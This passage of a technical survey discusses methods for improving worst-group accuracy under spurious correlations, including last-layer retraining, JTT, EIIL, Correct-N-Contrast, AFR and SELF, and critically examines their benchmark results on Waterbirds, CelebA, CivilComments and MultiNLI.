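All the experiments above gave the last layer extra data from the validation set. LaBonte and colleagues then considered a developer who has only a training set. They split the training set at random, trained a network by class-balanced ERM on 95% of it, and retrained the last layer with class balancing on the other 5%. They compared this network with one trained by class-balanced ERM on the whole training set. Neither procedure used group labels or tuning. They called the approach a "free lunch" because it needs no additional data or annotations.

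| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM on all training data | 72.6% ± 3.2 | 66.3% ± 3.2 | 60.2% ± 2.7 | 67.4% ± 2.4 |
| ERM on 95%, last layer on 5% | 72.4% ± 3.5 | 74.1% ± 2.1 | 80.7% ± 1.1 | 64.4% ± 1.1 |
| Expected worst-group examples in the 5% | 3 | 69 | 889 | 76 |

The gain was 20 points on CivilComments and 8 on CelebA, but Waterbirds showed no gain and MultiNLI lost 3 points. The last row, calculated from the group sizes, shows why the Waterbirds result is unsurprising, since a last layer can learn very little from three waterbirds on land. The evidence is thin for counting Waterbirds among the improvements, as the paper's text does. Adding half of the validation set before splitting gave 83.1%, compared with 81.9% for ERM, a difference well within the standard deviations.

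Another table in the same appendix is captioned as showing the same results but has different numbers: 77.9% on CivilComments, 77.4% on Waterbirds, 73.0% on CelebA and 63.0% on MultiNLI. The caption also describes them as the best over four splits, so they may come from an earlier form of the experiment. Picking the best split by worst-group accuracy would require group labels. The discrepancy matters most on Waterbirds, where one table shows a gain of five points and the other shows none. The paper's headline claim of up to 17% improvement fits 77.9% on CivilComments better than 80.7%. *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, a 2023 workshop paper by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, had already given the same 17%.

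LaBonte and colleagues suggest that giving up 5% of the training data caused the loss on MultiNLI, because ERM there needs all the data it can get. This is probably not the whole explanation, since class-balanced retraining on the validation data scored about as low (64.7%) even though the network in that experiment had trained on the entire training set. In both cases the new layer learned from a much smaller sample with the same group imbalance, and there was no class imbalance to correct.

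The gains on the other benchmarks are harder to explain. For fixed features, the last layer with the lowest average loss depends only on the distribution of the data, and a random 5% of the training set has the same distribution as the rest. In the earlier two-feature example, refitting the layer on such data would give the background the same weight of 2.94. LaBonte and colleagues found that the examples had to be new to the network. When they retrained the last layer on the training data itself, the scores stayed within two points of class-balanced ERM on all four benchmarks. But they left open why new examples with the same imbalance help.

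### Neural collapse and the maximum margin

LaBonte and Muthukumar returned to this question with Hill and colleagues in December 2025. The team began with a hypothesis that combines two known effects, and it would explain how an equally imbalanced held-out set could help:

1. Late in training, the features of all training examples in a class can shrink towards the class's mean, which researchers call neural collapse. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so the mean for the blond class lies close to a typical blond woman, and ERM fits a last layer biased towards women.
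2. Collapse happens only on examples that the network has trained on. Held-out blond men keep features of their own.
3. Gradient descent on an unpenalised logistic loss moves, in the long run, towards the maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The nearest examples fix this boundary, however many others lie behind them, so it might be less sensitive to group imbalance. Earlier theory shows that under certain conditions it approaches the best possible worst-group accuracy as the data grow.

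To test for collapse, Hill and colleagues tracked the measure

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure is zero if every example sits exactly at its class mean. Storing the two matrices for a ResNet-50 would take 150 gibibytes of memory, so the team estimated the trace instead. If the entries of a random vector $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of $v^\top M v$ is the trace of $M$, and computing this product never requires writing out the matrix. They averaged over ten random vectors for the image benchmarks and three for the text benchmarks.

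No benchmark showed a strong sign of collapse. The measure of collapse fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out data differed by no more than a factor of ten.

One reason for caution about this result is that the feature vectors they measured for ResNet-50 had 100,352 entries, exactly 49 times the 2,048 features that its last layer uses. This suggests they took the features before the network averages them over a 7-by-7 grid of image positions. The unaveraged features also vary with where the bird or face appears in the picture, so they could stay spread out even if the averaged features had collapsed.

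The evidence on margins doesn't depend on that choice. In theory, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier at a worst-case rate of $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, which is 0.24 at 10,000 steps and still 0.21 at 100,000. In practice, the retrained layers had not converged to the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. Hill and colleagues also tested, and rejected, the hypothesis that a larger minimum margin for a group in the held-out set goes with higher test accuracy on that group. The correlations were about 0.3 on Waterbirds, between −0.14 and 0.06 on CivilComments, and at most 0.53 on the other two benchmarks.

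### Controlled group ratios

Hill and colleagues offer a simpler alternative explanation, that last-layer retraining helps when the held-out set has better group balance than the data used for ERM. To test it, they controlled the group ratio, which is the size of each class's minority group divided by the size of its majority group. At a ratio of 0.05, a class with 1,000 majority examples has 50 minority ones. At 1.0, the groups are equal in size and last-layer retraining becomes DFR.

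They set the ratio to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the ERM training set and the held-out set. They kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. The ERM baselines also trained on the held-out data, so the retrained models did not have more data to learn from. On Waterbirds, for example, they compared ERM on all the data with ERM on 80% followed by last-layer retraining on the other 20%.

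Retraining improved clearly on ERM only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the ERM training set, and it did worse when the ratio was lower. When the two sets had the same ratio, retraining and ERM had similar worst-group accuracies, especially on CivilComments. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds and CelebA with Swin-Tiny, a transformer about the same size as ResNet-50.

Hill and colleagues also report correlations between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and last-layer retraining, which average 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.75 on CelebA, 0.997 on CivilComments and 0.80 on MultiNLI. These correlations are weaker evidence than the direct comparison because the design has only five ratios and one CelebA coefficient is just 0.35. A high correlation would also appear if retraining added the same number of points at every ratio, as the "free lunch" claim would predict.

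MultiNLI only partly fits the explanation, because its worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. The team explains this drop by citing a 2025 finding by other researchers that the best mix for MultiNLI over-represents the majority groups.

They then ran the comparison on the four benchmarks with their natural proportions, drawing the Waterbirds held-out set from the training data instead of the validation data. Without class balancing at either stage, last-layer retraining was worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four. So setting data aside to retrain the last layer is not enough to improve worst-group accuracy.

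### How upsampling weakened the baseline

The 2023 experiment used class balancing at both stages, but it helped the last layer more than the full network, mainly because of how the team balanced the classes. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared three methods of class balancing in ordinary training in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*: subsetting (discarding examples), upsampling (drawing the smaller class more often) and upweighting (multiplying its loss). They trained networks until the training loss was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times the usual number of steps.

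On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting collapsed during training and ended no better than without class balancing. The team believes that the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class. This is plausible because, over 20 epochs of upsampled training on CelebA, each blond photograph appears about 67 times and each non-blond one about 12 times. With that much repetition, a network can memorise the 1,387 photographs of blond men without learning to recognise new ones.

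Subsetting avoids the repetition and did better on both datasets, since it keeps every blond man while discarding most of the non-blond people. It did harm on Waterbirds, where the larger class, landbirds, has a small minority group of its own, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of that group. A developer without group labels can't easily tell which situation applies. As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues proposed in the same 2024 paper to discard only part of the larger class and upsample the rest. This mixture beat all three methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it didn't beat subsetting on CelebA.

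The 2023 "free lunch" experiment used upsampling for its ERM baseline. On CivilComments, the upsampled network scored 60.2%, no better than the 63.8% without class balancing. On CelebA, upsampling helped (66.3% against 44.1%), but worst-group accuracy still declined during training. Retraining therefore started from networks in which class balancing had partly or wholly failed, which left a lot of room for improvement.

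The last layer is much less vulnerable to the problem because it fits only a linear function to fixed features. In LaBonte and colleagues' 2023 experiments, class balancing by sampling and by subsetting gave nearly the same results at the last layer, 73.7% and 74.6% on CelebA and 80.4% and 80.2% on CivilComments. The last layer is not fully immune, though, since Hill and colleagues found that DFR on CelebA did better with subsetting than with upsampling or upweighting, however they had balanced the original network. They also found that ordinary training collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments when they upsampled or upweighted groups instead of classes, so group labels do not prevent the collapse.

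The comparison table in the 2023 paper already contained a sign that the ERM baseline was weak. It includes results from earlier work for class upsampling with early stopping, which halts training before the collapse. That method reached 76.8% on CelebA and 78.9% on CivilComments, close to the 73.7% and 80.4% for class-balanced retraining on validation data. But the earlier work used worst-group accuracy to choose when to stop, which requires group labels.

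### What class-balanced retraining can still do

The remaining "free lunch" is a reliable way to get the benefit of class balancing. Hill and colleagues tested every combination of balancing methods for the ERM stage and the last layer. Class-balanced retraining could match the best class-balanced ERM network even when it started from a badly balanced one. On CelebA, for example, upweighted ERM did very poorly, but retraining its last layer brought it within one standard deviation of ERM with subsetting, the best of the ERM networks. The developer doesn't need group labels to pick a balancing method or a stopping point for the full network, and only has to retrain the last layer.

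Three combinations, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter. But with 16 combinations per benchmark and three runs each, a few differences of that size could arise by chance.

Zhang's master's thesis, *Group Robustness under the Microscope* (2025), reaches the same conclusion about group balance. It covers the same work as the 2024 and 2025 papers, which Zhang co-wrote, so it isn't independent confirmation.

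If the explanation is right, DFR is probably the ceiling for last-layer retraining without group labels, as Hill and colleagues argue, because a method can gain only to the extent that it improves the group balance. Class balancing falls short of DFR by 13 points on CelebA and 6 points on MultiNLI. Closing the gap on CelebA requires giving blond men more weight than blond women without labels that distinguish them. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) tries to do this by giving more weight to held-out examples that the ERM network predicts poorly, and selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) by choosing examples that one model gets wrong or on which two models disagree.

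## How does a reference classifier produce proxy groups?

A blond man and a blond woman in CelebA have the same class label, so a developer who wants to give the man more weight needs another way to tell them apart. The developer can use a classifier's mistakes, which can be found with only class labels. If the classifier relies on gender, it will misclassify blond men much more often than blond women. A classifier whose predictions are used to guess groups, and which is not deployed, is called a reference classifier, and the guessed groups are called proxy groups.

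### When errors point to the minority

The earlier two-feature Waterbirds example shows what the idea depends on. In its training data, 5% of the birds are on the wrong background for their class. The table compares the ERM network with two classifiers that each use one feature.

| Reference classifier | Error rate, matching background | Error rate, mismatched background | Mismatched birds among all errors |
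|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| ERM, both features | 0.7% | 68.1% | 84% |
| Bird only | 15.9% | 15.9% | 5% |

If a classifier uses only the background, its errors identify the minority groups perfectly. If it uses only the bird, its errors give no information about the background, because birds on mismatched backgrounds make up 5% of its errors and 5% of the data. An ERM classifier falls between these two, so its errors identify the minority groups imperfectly.

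Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, tested this dependence on coloured handwritten digits. Colour matched the label in 85% of the training images, and they varied the share of labels flipped at random. With 25% flipped, shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, so ERM learned the colour, and their method worked well with ERM as the reference. With 10% to 20% flipped, the method beat ERM but did worse than training with environment labels. With fewer than 10% flipped, ERM learned the shape and the method failed, but this failure matters less because ERM itself did well. When they replaced the reference with a fixed rule that used only colour, the method worked at every noise level.

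Errors also have causes other than the spurious attribute. A classifier tends to make more errors on a rare class, whatever the background, and an incorrectly labelled image counts as an error even when the prediction is right. A network that has memorised its training set makes no errors on it.

Training data alone also cannot always determine which features are spurious. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves that, for a family of graph datasets, two problems with different features to trust can produce the same pooled training data. Any algorithm that sees only this data must fail on one of them. Similarly, nothing in a collection of bird photographs determines that the bird is the core feature and the background the spurious one. In the benchmark experiments below, the researchers supplied the missing information by using group labels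 for model selection.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the errors directly. Their method, JTT, trains a reference classifier $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ for a limited number of passes through the training set (epochs) and collects the examples that it misclassifies:

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

It then trains a second full network with more weight on this error set:

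$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

In practice, each epoch includes every example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once. Tuning gave $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ values of 100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 6 on the two text benchmarks. The second stage is otherwise ordinary ERM. (Nguyen and colleagues describe it as group DRO on the inferred groups, which is a mistake.)

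Liu and colleagues reported how over-represented each group was in the error set. The shares below are calculated from those figures, and the last column applies the tuned $\lambda_{\text{up}}$.

| Group | Share of training data | Share of error set | Share after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 53% | 48% |
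| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 1% | 13% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 9% | 8% |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 76% | 65% |
| Non-blond men | 41.1% | 13% | 19% |
| Non-blond women | 44.0% | under 1% | 9% |

Over half of the Waterbirds error set and about 89% of the CelebA error set come from groups in which the spurious attribute predicts the correct class. Most of these examples are waterbirds on water and blond women. Liu and colleagues attribute their high numbers to class imbalance, since waterbirds and blond people are the rarer classes. JTT is therefore partly a form of class balancing, but it also changes the mix within each class. Upweighting lowers the ratio of waterbirds on water to waterbirds on land from 19 in the training data to 3, but lowers the ratio of blond women to blond men only from 16.5 to about 8.

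The extra waterbirds on water improved worst-group accuracy, which fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set. When they instead replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The mix of groups therefore matters much more than the particular images, which agrees with what Hill and colleagues later found for last-layer retraining.

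On CivilComments, the error set was almost the same as the toxic class. By the same calculation, it contained about 97% of the toxic comments that mention an identity and at most about 1% of the non-toxic comments that mention any given identity. JTT's good result on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that errors can identify groups. Liu and colleagues note that simple class balancing does about as well as group DRO here.

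They also found that the error set should stay fixed for long periods. On Waterbirds, recomputing it from the second network's errors every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1% and 72.1%, while recomputing it every 30 or 50 epochs gave 86.8% and 88.6%. This is probably because the second network stops relying on the background as it improves, so its errors no longer identify the minority groups.

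### Choosing the split that most violates invariance

Creager and colleagues reach a similar split from a different starting point. Invariant learning looks for a classifier $\Phi$ whose output means the same thing in every environment, where an environment is a subset of the data such as the scans from one hospital. For any output $h$ and two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2].$$

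Normally the developer has to supply the environments. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) instead fixes a reference classifier $\tilde\Phi$ and looks for the two environments in which the classifier violates this equation most. If the reference looks only at the background, we can put all birds with matching backgrounds in $e_1$ and all the others in $e_2$. Among images with water backgrounds, every bird in $e_1$ is then a waterbird and every bird in $e_2$ is a landbird. Creager and colleagues prove that no split can produce a larger gap.

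To find the split without knowing the backgrounds, EIIL gives each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. It starts from random values and adjusts them by gradient steps to maximise

$$\sum_{e} \left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i\big) \right\rVert_{w=1},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $w$ rescales the reference's scores. If the gradient is zero in an environment, rescaling the scores slightly would not improve the predictions there. A large gradient means that the reference is too confident or not confident enough.

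For two classes, coded as $y_i = \pm 1$, and the logistic loss, an example with score $s_i$ contributes

$$\frac{-\,y_i s_i}{1 + e^{\,y_i s_i}}$$

to the gradient. This is negative if the reference classified the example correctly and positive if it did not. Contributions of opposite sign cancel within an environment, so the objective is largest when one environment holds all the errors and the other holds everything else. In this case the ideal split is the one that JTT uses, although the search can leave examples with very small contributions undecided. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues noticed that a faster version of their method kept splitting the data by the reference's errors, so they used the errors directly.

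EIIL and JTT differ more in the second stage. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues ran group DRO on the two inferred environments. Group DRO sets the environments' weights during training and needs no $\lambda_{\text{up}}$. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with true group labels. The reference classifier was trained for one epoch, and training it longer made the final result worse.

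On CivilComments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%. But model selection picked a constant classifier as the reference, which assigns the same class to every comment. Its errors are all the comments of the other class, so the final model was trained by group DRO with classes in place of groups. As with JTT, most or all of the gain on CivilComments therefore came from correcting class imbalance.

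### Crossing the class with the prediction

An error set lumps together waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, although their backgrounds are opposite. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, keep them apart by combining the true class with the reference's prediction:

| | Reference predicts waterbird | Reference predicts landbird |
|---|---|---|
| True waterbird | Probably on water | Probably on land |
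| True landbird | Probably on water | Probably on land |

The prediction now serves as a guess at the spurious attribute itself. It matched the true attribute for 94.7% of examples on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. Zhang and colleagues found that grouping examples by clustering the reference classifier's features, with as many clusters as classes, worked better than using its predictions.

Correct-N-Contrast (CNC) uses the four cells to choose comparisons for training a second network. For each example, or anchor, it draws positives with the same class but a different reference prediction, and negatives with a different class but the same prediction. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the normalised features of the anchor, a positive and a negative, each positive contributes the loss

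$$-\log \frac{\exp(z^\top z^+/\tau)}{\sum_{m}\exp(z^\top z^+_m/\tau) + \sum_{n}\exp(z^\top z^-_n/\tau)},$$

where the sums run over all the anchor's positives and negatives, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as the anchor moves closer to its positives and away from its negatives. A waterbird on land, for instance, moves towards waterbirds on water and away from landbirds on land. Training combines this loss with the ordinary classification loss.

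Zhang and colleagues support the approach with a bound on the gap between each class's worst-group loss and its average loss. The gap is at most a constant times the average distance between the features of the class's groups, plus a term that shrinks as the smallest group grows. Bringing the groups' features closer together therefore lowers the bound.

CNC reached worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, close to the 89.9% and 88.9% that Zhang and colleagues report for group DRO. When the same team chose positives and negatives by class alone, without the proxy groups, worst-group accuracy was only 62.3% on Waterbirds and 61.5% on CelebA. The method also lowers average accuracy, which on CivilComments was 81.7%, compared with 92.1% for ERM.

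### AFR: weighting examples for the last layer

JTT, EIIL and CNC all train a second full network. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, apply the same premise to the last layer alone. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) works as follows:

1. Split the training set at random into 80% and 20%.
2. Train a network on the 80% by ordinary ERM until it converges.
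3. Run the other 20%, the reweighting set, through the network once. Save the features and the probability $\hat p_i$ that the network gives to each example's true class.
4. Give each example the weight
$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_{j} \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}},$$
where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples of class $y$ in the reweighting set.
5. Starting from the old last layer $\hat\phi$, fit a new one, $\phi$, by minimising
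$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(\phi; x_i, y_i) + \lambda \lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert_2^2.$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly AFR favours badly predicted examples. At $\gamma = 0$ only the class correction remains, and the method becomes class-balanced last-layer retraining with an added penalty. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, discourages the new layer from moving far from the old one. This limits overfitting and keeps the layer from sacrificing the majority groups to fit a few hard examples. (DFR's penalty instead pulls the weights towards zero.)

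Take $\gamma = 4.4$ and two waterbirds. The network gives the true class a probability of 0.95 for the one on water and 0.05 for the one on land. Before normalisation and class correction, their weights are

$$e^{-4.4 \times 0.95} \approx 0.015 \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-4.4 \times 0.05} \approx 0.80,$$

so the badly predicted bird counts about 52 times as much. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, so the class correction lowers a landbird's weight by that factor. The waterbird on land therefore counts about 174 times as much as a landbird with a probability of 0.95.

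Qiu and colleagues added up the weights in each Waterbirds group at this value of $\gamma$. The other columns are calculated from the group sizes.

| Group | Expected images in the 20% | Unweighted share | Share at $\gamma = 0$ | Share at $\gamma = 4.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 73.0% | 47.5% | 23% |
| Landbirds on water | 37 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Waterbirds on land | 11 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 31% |
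| Waterbirds on water | 211 | 22.0% | 47.5% | 31% |

The groups end up with much closer to equal weight, without anyone labelling backgrounds. Within the waterbird class, the groups are equal to the nearest percentage point. The classes are no longer equal, since waterbirds now have 62% of the weight.

However, about 11 photographs receive 31% of the weight. The effective sample size, $1/\sum_i \mu_i^2$, is a common measure of how much data a weighted set contains. With the group shares above, it can't exceed about 100, although the reweighting set has 959 images. Qiu and colleagues found that the effective sample size on Waterbirds drops steeply until $\gamma$ reaches about 6 and then levels off.

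### Benchmark results

The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Qiu and colleagues reported in 2023, plus results for EIIL from the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. CivilComments uses the 16 overlapping groups. In the chest X-ray task, the class is pneumonia and the spurious attribute is the source of the scan.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Chest X-rays |
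|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% | 4.4% |
| EIIL | No | 77.2% | 81.7% | – | 67.0% | – |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 52.3% |
| CNC | No | 88.5% | 88.8% | – | 68.9% | – |
| AFR | No | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 56.0% |
| DFR | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% | – |

AFR achieved 81% to 89% of DFR's gain over ERM on each of the four usual benchmarks. This is a strong result for a method that trains without group labels, and on Waterbirds DFR also had the advantage of a validation set with balanced backgrounds. AFR had higher average accuracy than JTT on every benchmark in the table except CivilComments.

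Small differences in the table are less informative because many of the numbers come from different papers. When Zhang and colleagues reran JTT on Waterbirds, for example, they got 83.8%, about three points below the original result. Qiu and colleagues tested AFR's lead over the next best method that trains without group labels. The lead was significant at the usual 0.05 level on Waterbirds (p = 0.022), but not on MultiNLI (p = 0.07) or the X-rays (p = 0.10).

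The exact formula for the weights matters little. Replacing $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$ with $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$ or $\hat p^{-\gamma}$ gave 89.3% and 89.1% on Waterbirds, within the variation between runs. The size of the held-out split also had a limited effect. Holding out 10% to 50% of the training set gave 88.8% to 90.4% on Waterbirds and 80.9% to 84.2% on CelebA. Qiu and colleagues also tried AFR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no known spurious attribute, where it lowered average accuracy only from 95.1% to 94.9%.

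### Why AFR falls short on CelebA

AFR trails DFR by six points on CelebA, and Qiu and colleagues traced the gap to AFR's example weights. With $\gamma = 0$, blond men had too little weight for the new layer to fit them well. With $\gamma = 4$, accuracy rose for blond men and blond women, but blond women had so much weight that accuracy on non-blond women dropped sharply. No value of $\gamma$ came close to balancing the groups. When the team used group-balanced weights on the same reweighting set, worst-group accuracy reached about 86%.

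A different weighting formula would probably not help, because any rule based only on the class and $\hat p$ gives the same weight to a blond man and a blond woman with the same $\hat p$. Such a rule can equalise the two groups only if blond men are at least as numerous as blond women somewhere in the range of $\hat p$. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, ERM correctly classified 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women in the test set. If those rates hold for data with the training proportions, misclassified blond women still outnumber misclassified blond men by 3.4 to 1.

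Qiu and colleagues checked this by training a small neural network solely to balance the groups, using the true group labels. The network chose weights from the class and the reference's predicted probabilities, and it failed to balance the groups on CelebA. One network's failure isn't proof, but it suggests that the limit comes from the information in those inputs, not from AFR's formula. They conclude that any method that only reweights data by such predictions, including JTT, is unlikely to do as well as possible on CelebA. CNC partly avoids this limit because it compares features and doesn't depend on equal group weights, which may explain its lead of nearly seven points.

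### Weak references and unseen data

JTT, EIIL and CNC look for errors in the same data that trained the reference, so they have to stop it from memorising that data. JTT's reference for CelebA trained for one epoch. On Waterbirds it trained for 60, but with a hundredth of the learning rate and 10,000 times the weight decay that Liu and colleagues chose for ERM. For CNC, Zhang and colleagues use strong weight decay or early stopping. Weakening the reference can also make its errors more informative. Creager and colleagues suspect that ERM learns easy features such as background colour early in training, before it has learned much about the birds.

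AFR needs no such intervention because a network that fits its training data perfectly still makes errors on new examples, and its error rate is much higher in the minority groups. However, the fifth of the data that AFR holds out no longer helps to train the features, and AFR can find minority examples only in that fifth.

The two approaches differ greatly in computing time. According to Qiu and colleagues, AFR takes 6% longer than ERM on average, JTT 205% longer and CNC 550% longer. JTT trains only twice but takes three times as long as ERM, because its heavily regularised reference converges slowly and its second stage repeats the error set many times. On Waterbirds, by the earlier calculation, each epoch of that stage contains about 30,000 images instead of 4,795. A weak reference doesn't have to add much time, though. On Waterbirds, EIIL's single-epoch reference and its search for environments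 added only 0.4% to the time for group DRO.

Tuning widens the difference in training time between JTT and AFR. Each time developers change how long JTT's reference classifier trains, they must build a new error set and retrain the second network. AFR reuses the first network and its saved features for every setting, and training each new last layer takes less than a minute. Qiu and colleagues could therefore try 165 combinations of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ on Waterbirds and 260 on MultiNLI.

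AFR's settings still matter. Qiu and colleagues claim that its results on CelebA are almost constant across values of $\gamma$, but for that comparison they stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they instead trained for exactly 100 steps without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% at $\gamma = 2$ to 72.1% at $\gamma = 4$ and 61.0% at $\gamma = 8$. On Waterbirds it rose from 76.2% at $\gamma = 2$ to about 84% at the two higher values. A developer therefore can't assume that the best setting for one dataset will suit another. Finding it by worst-group accuracy takes some group labels, though Qiu and colleagues report that very few can be enough on Waterbirds.

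## Can disagreement between two models choose which examples to label?

JTT and AFR compare a model's prediction with the true class, so they need a class label for every example they search. Comparing two models' predictions requires no labels. Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which LaBonte and colleagues built in 2023, uses disagreement between two models to pick a small number of held-out examples. People label the classes of only those examples, and SELF adjusts the last layer on them. The hope is that the models will disagree most about birds on the wrong background, so the set will contain many of them without anyone recording a background.

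### How SELF works

1. Train a network by ERM with class labels, and save copies of it (checkpoints) along the way.
2. Run each held-out example $x$ through two models, $f$ and $g$, and compute a cost $c$ that grows with the difference between their outputs.
3. Select the $n$ examples with the highest cost from the held-out set $X$:
$$D = \arg\max_{S \subseteq X,\ |S| = n}\ \sum_{x \in S} c\big(f(x), g(x)\big).$$
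The costs simply add up, so this amounts to sorting the examples and taking the top $n$.
4. Ask annotators for the classes of the examples in $D$.
5. Train the last layer on $D$ with class balancing, starting from its ERM weights. This takes 500 steps for images and 1,000 for text.

SELF starts from the ERM weights instead of fitting a new layer from scratch, which is meant to limit overfitting to such a small set. LaBonte and colleagues tried six values of $n$ from 10 to 500 and four learning rates. They kept the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set, so SELF uses group labels for model selection but not for training.

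The four variants differ in what they compare:

| Variant | First output | Second output | Cost | Held-out class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Final ERM network | True class | Cross-entropy | All |
| Early-stop misclassification | Earlier checkpoint | True class | Cross-entropy | All |
| Dropout disagreement | Final ERM network | Same network with dropout | KL divergence | Only $n$ |
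| Early-stop disagreement | Final ERM network | Earlier checkpoint | KL divergence | Only $n$ |

The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. Misclassification SELF therefore ranks examples by the same quantity as AFR, but it keeps only the $n$ examples with the highest loss. Despite the name, it will include correctly classified examples if $n$ exceeds the number of errors.

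Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, normally during training. Here it acts on the last layer during prediction and switches off each unit with a probability of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The earlier checkpoints come from 10%, 20% or 50% of the way through training.

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If one model gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the other gives it $q_k$, the divergence is $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$. Suppose the final network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.05 for one bird and the checkpoint gives it 0.60. The divergence is about 0.70. If the probabilities for a second bird are 0.99 and 0.95, the divergence is about 0.02, so an annotator labels the first bird long before the second.

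### The workshop paper behind it

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar had already tried the idea with dropout alone in *Dropout Disagreement* (2022). They presented it as one-shot active learning, in which a model chooses all at once which examples people should label. They compared the network's predictions with and without dropout, requested class labels for the examples where the two disagreed, added a subsample of those where they agreed, and retrained the last layer. SELF replaced this yes-or-no test with a ranking, fixed the number of examples, and added the comparison with an earlier checkpoint.

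On Waterbirds, the 2022 method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% with 48 held-out class labels, averaged over five runs. DFR reached 91.8% with 599 class labels, about 12.5 times as many, and 599 group labels. ERM reached 71.3%. In one version of the abstract, LaBonte and colleagues claim 95% of DFR's performance on Waterbirds and CelebA with up to 7.5 times fewer class labels. In another, they claim 94% with up to 21 times fewer.

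Such a reduction in labeling is also easy to show on Waterbirds, because its validation set has balanced backgrounds. Even when trained on a few randomly chosen images, the last layer gains little from using the background.

### Results for every variant

The SELF paper includes a control that selects the $n$ examples at random. The table gives worst-group accuracies from 2023, with standard deviations over three runs for the four variants.

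| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced retraining, whole held-out set | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| Random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% | 79.2% |
| Misclassification | 92.6% ± 0.8 | 83.0% ± 6.1 | 62.7% ± 4.6 | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 77.6% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 92.2% ± 0.7 | 80.4% ± 3.9 | 65.8% ± 7.6 | 73.3% ± 1.2 | 77.9% |
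| Dropout disagreement | 92.3% ± 0.5 | 85.7% ± 1.6 | 69.9% ± 5.2 | 68.7% ± 3.4 | 79.2% |
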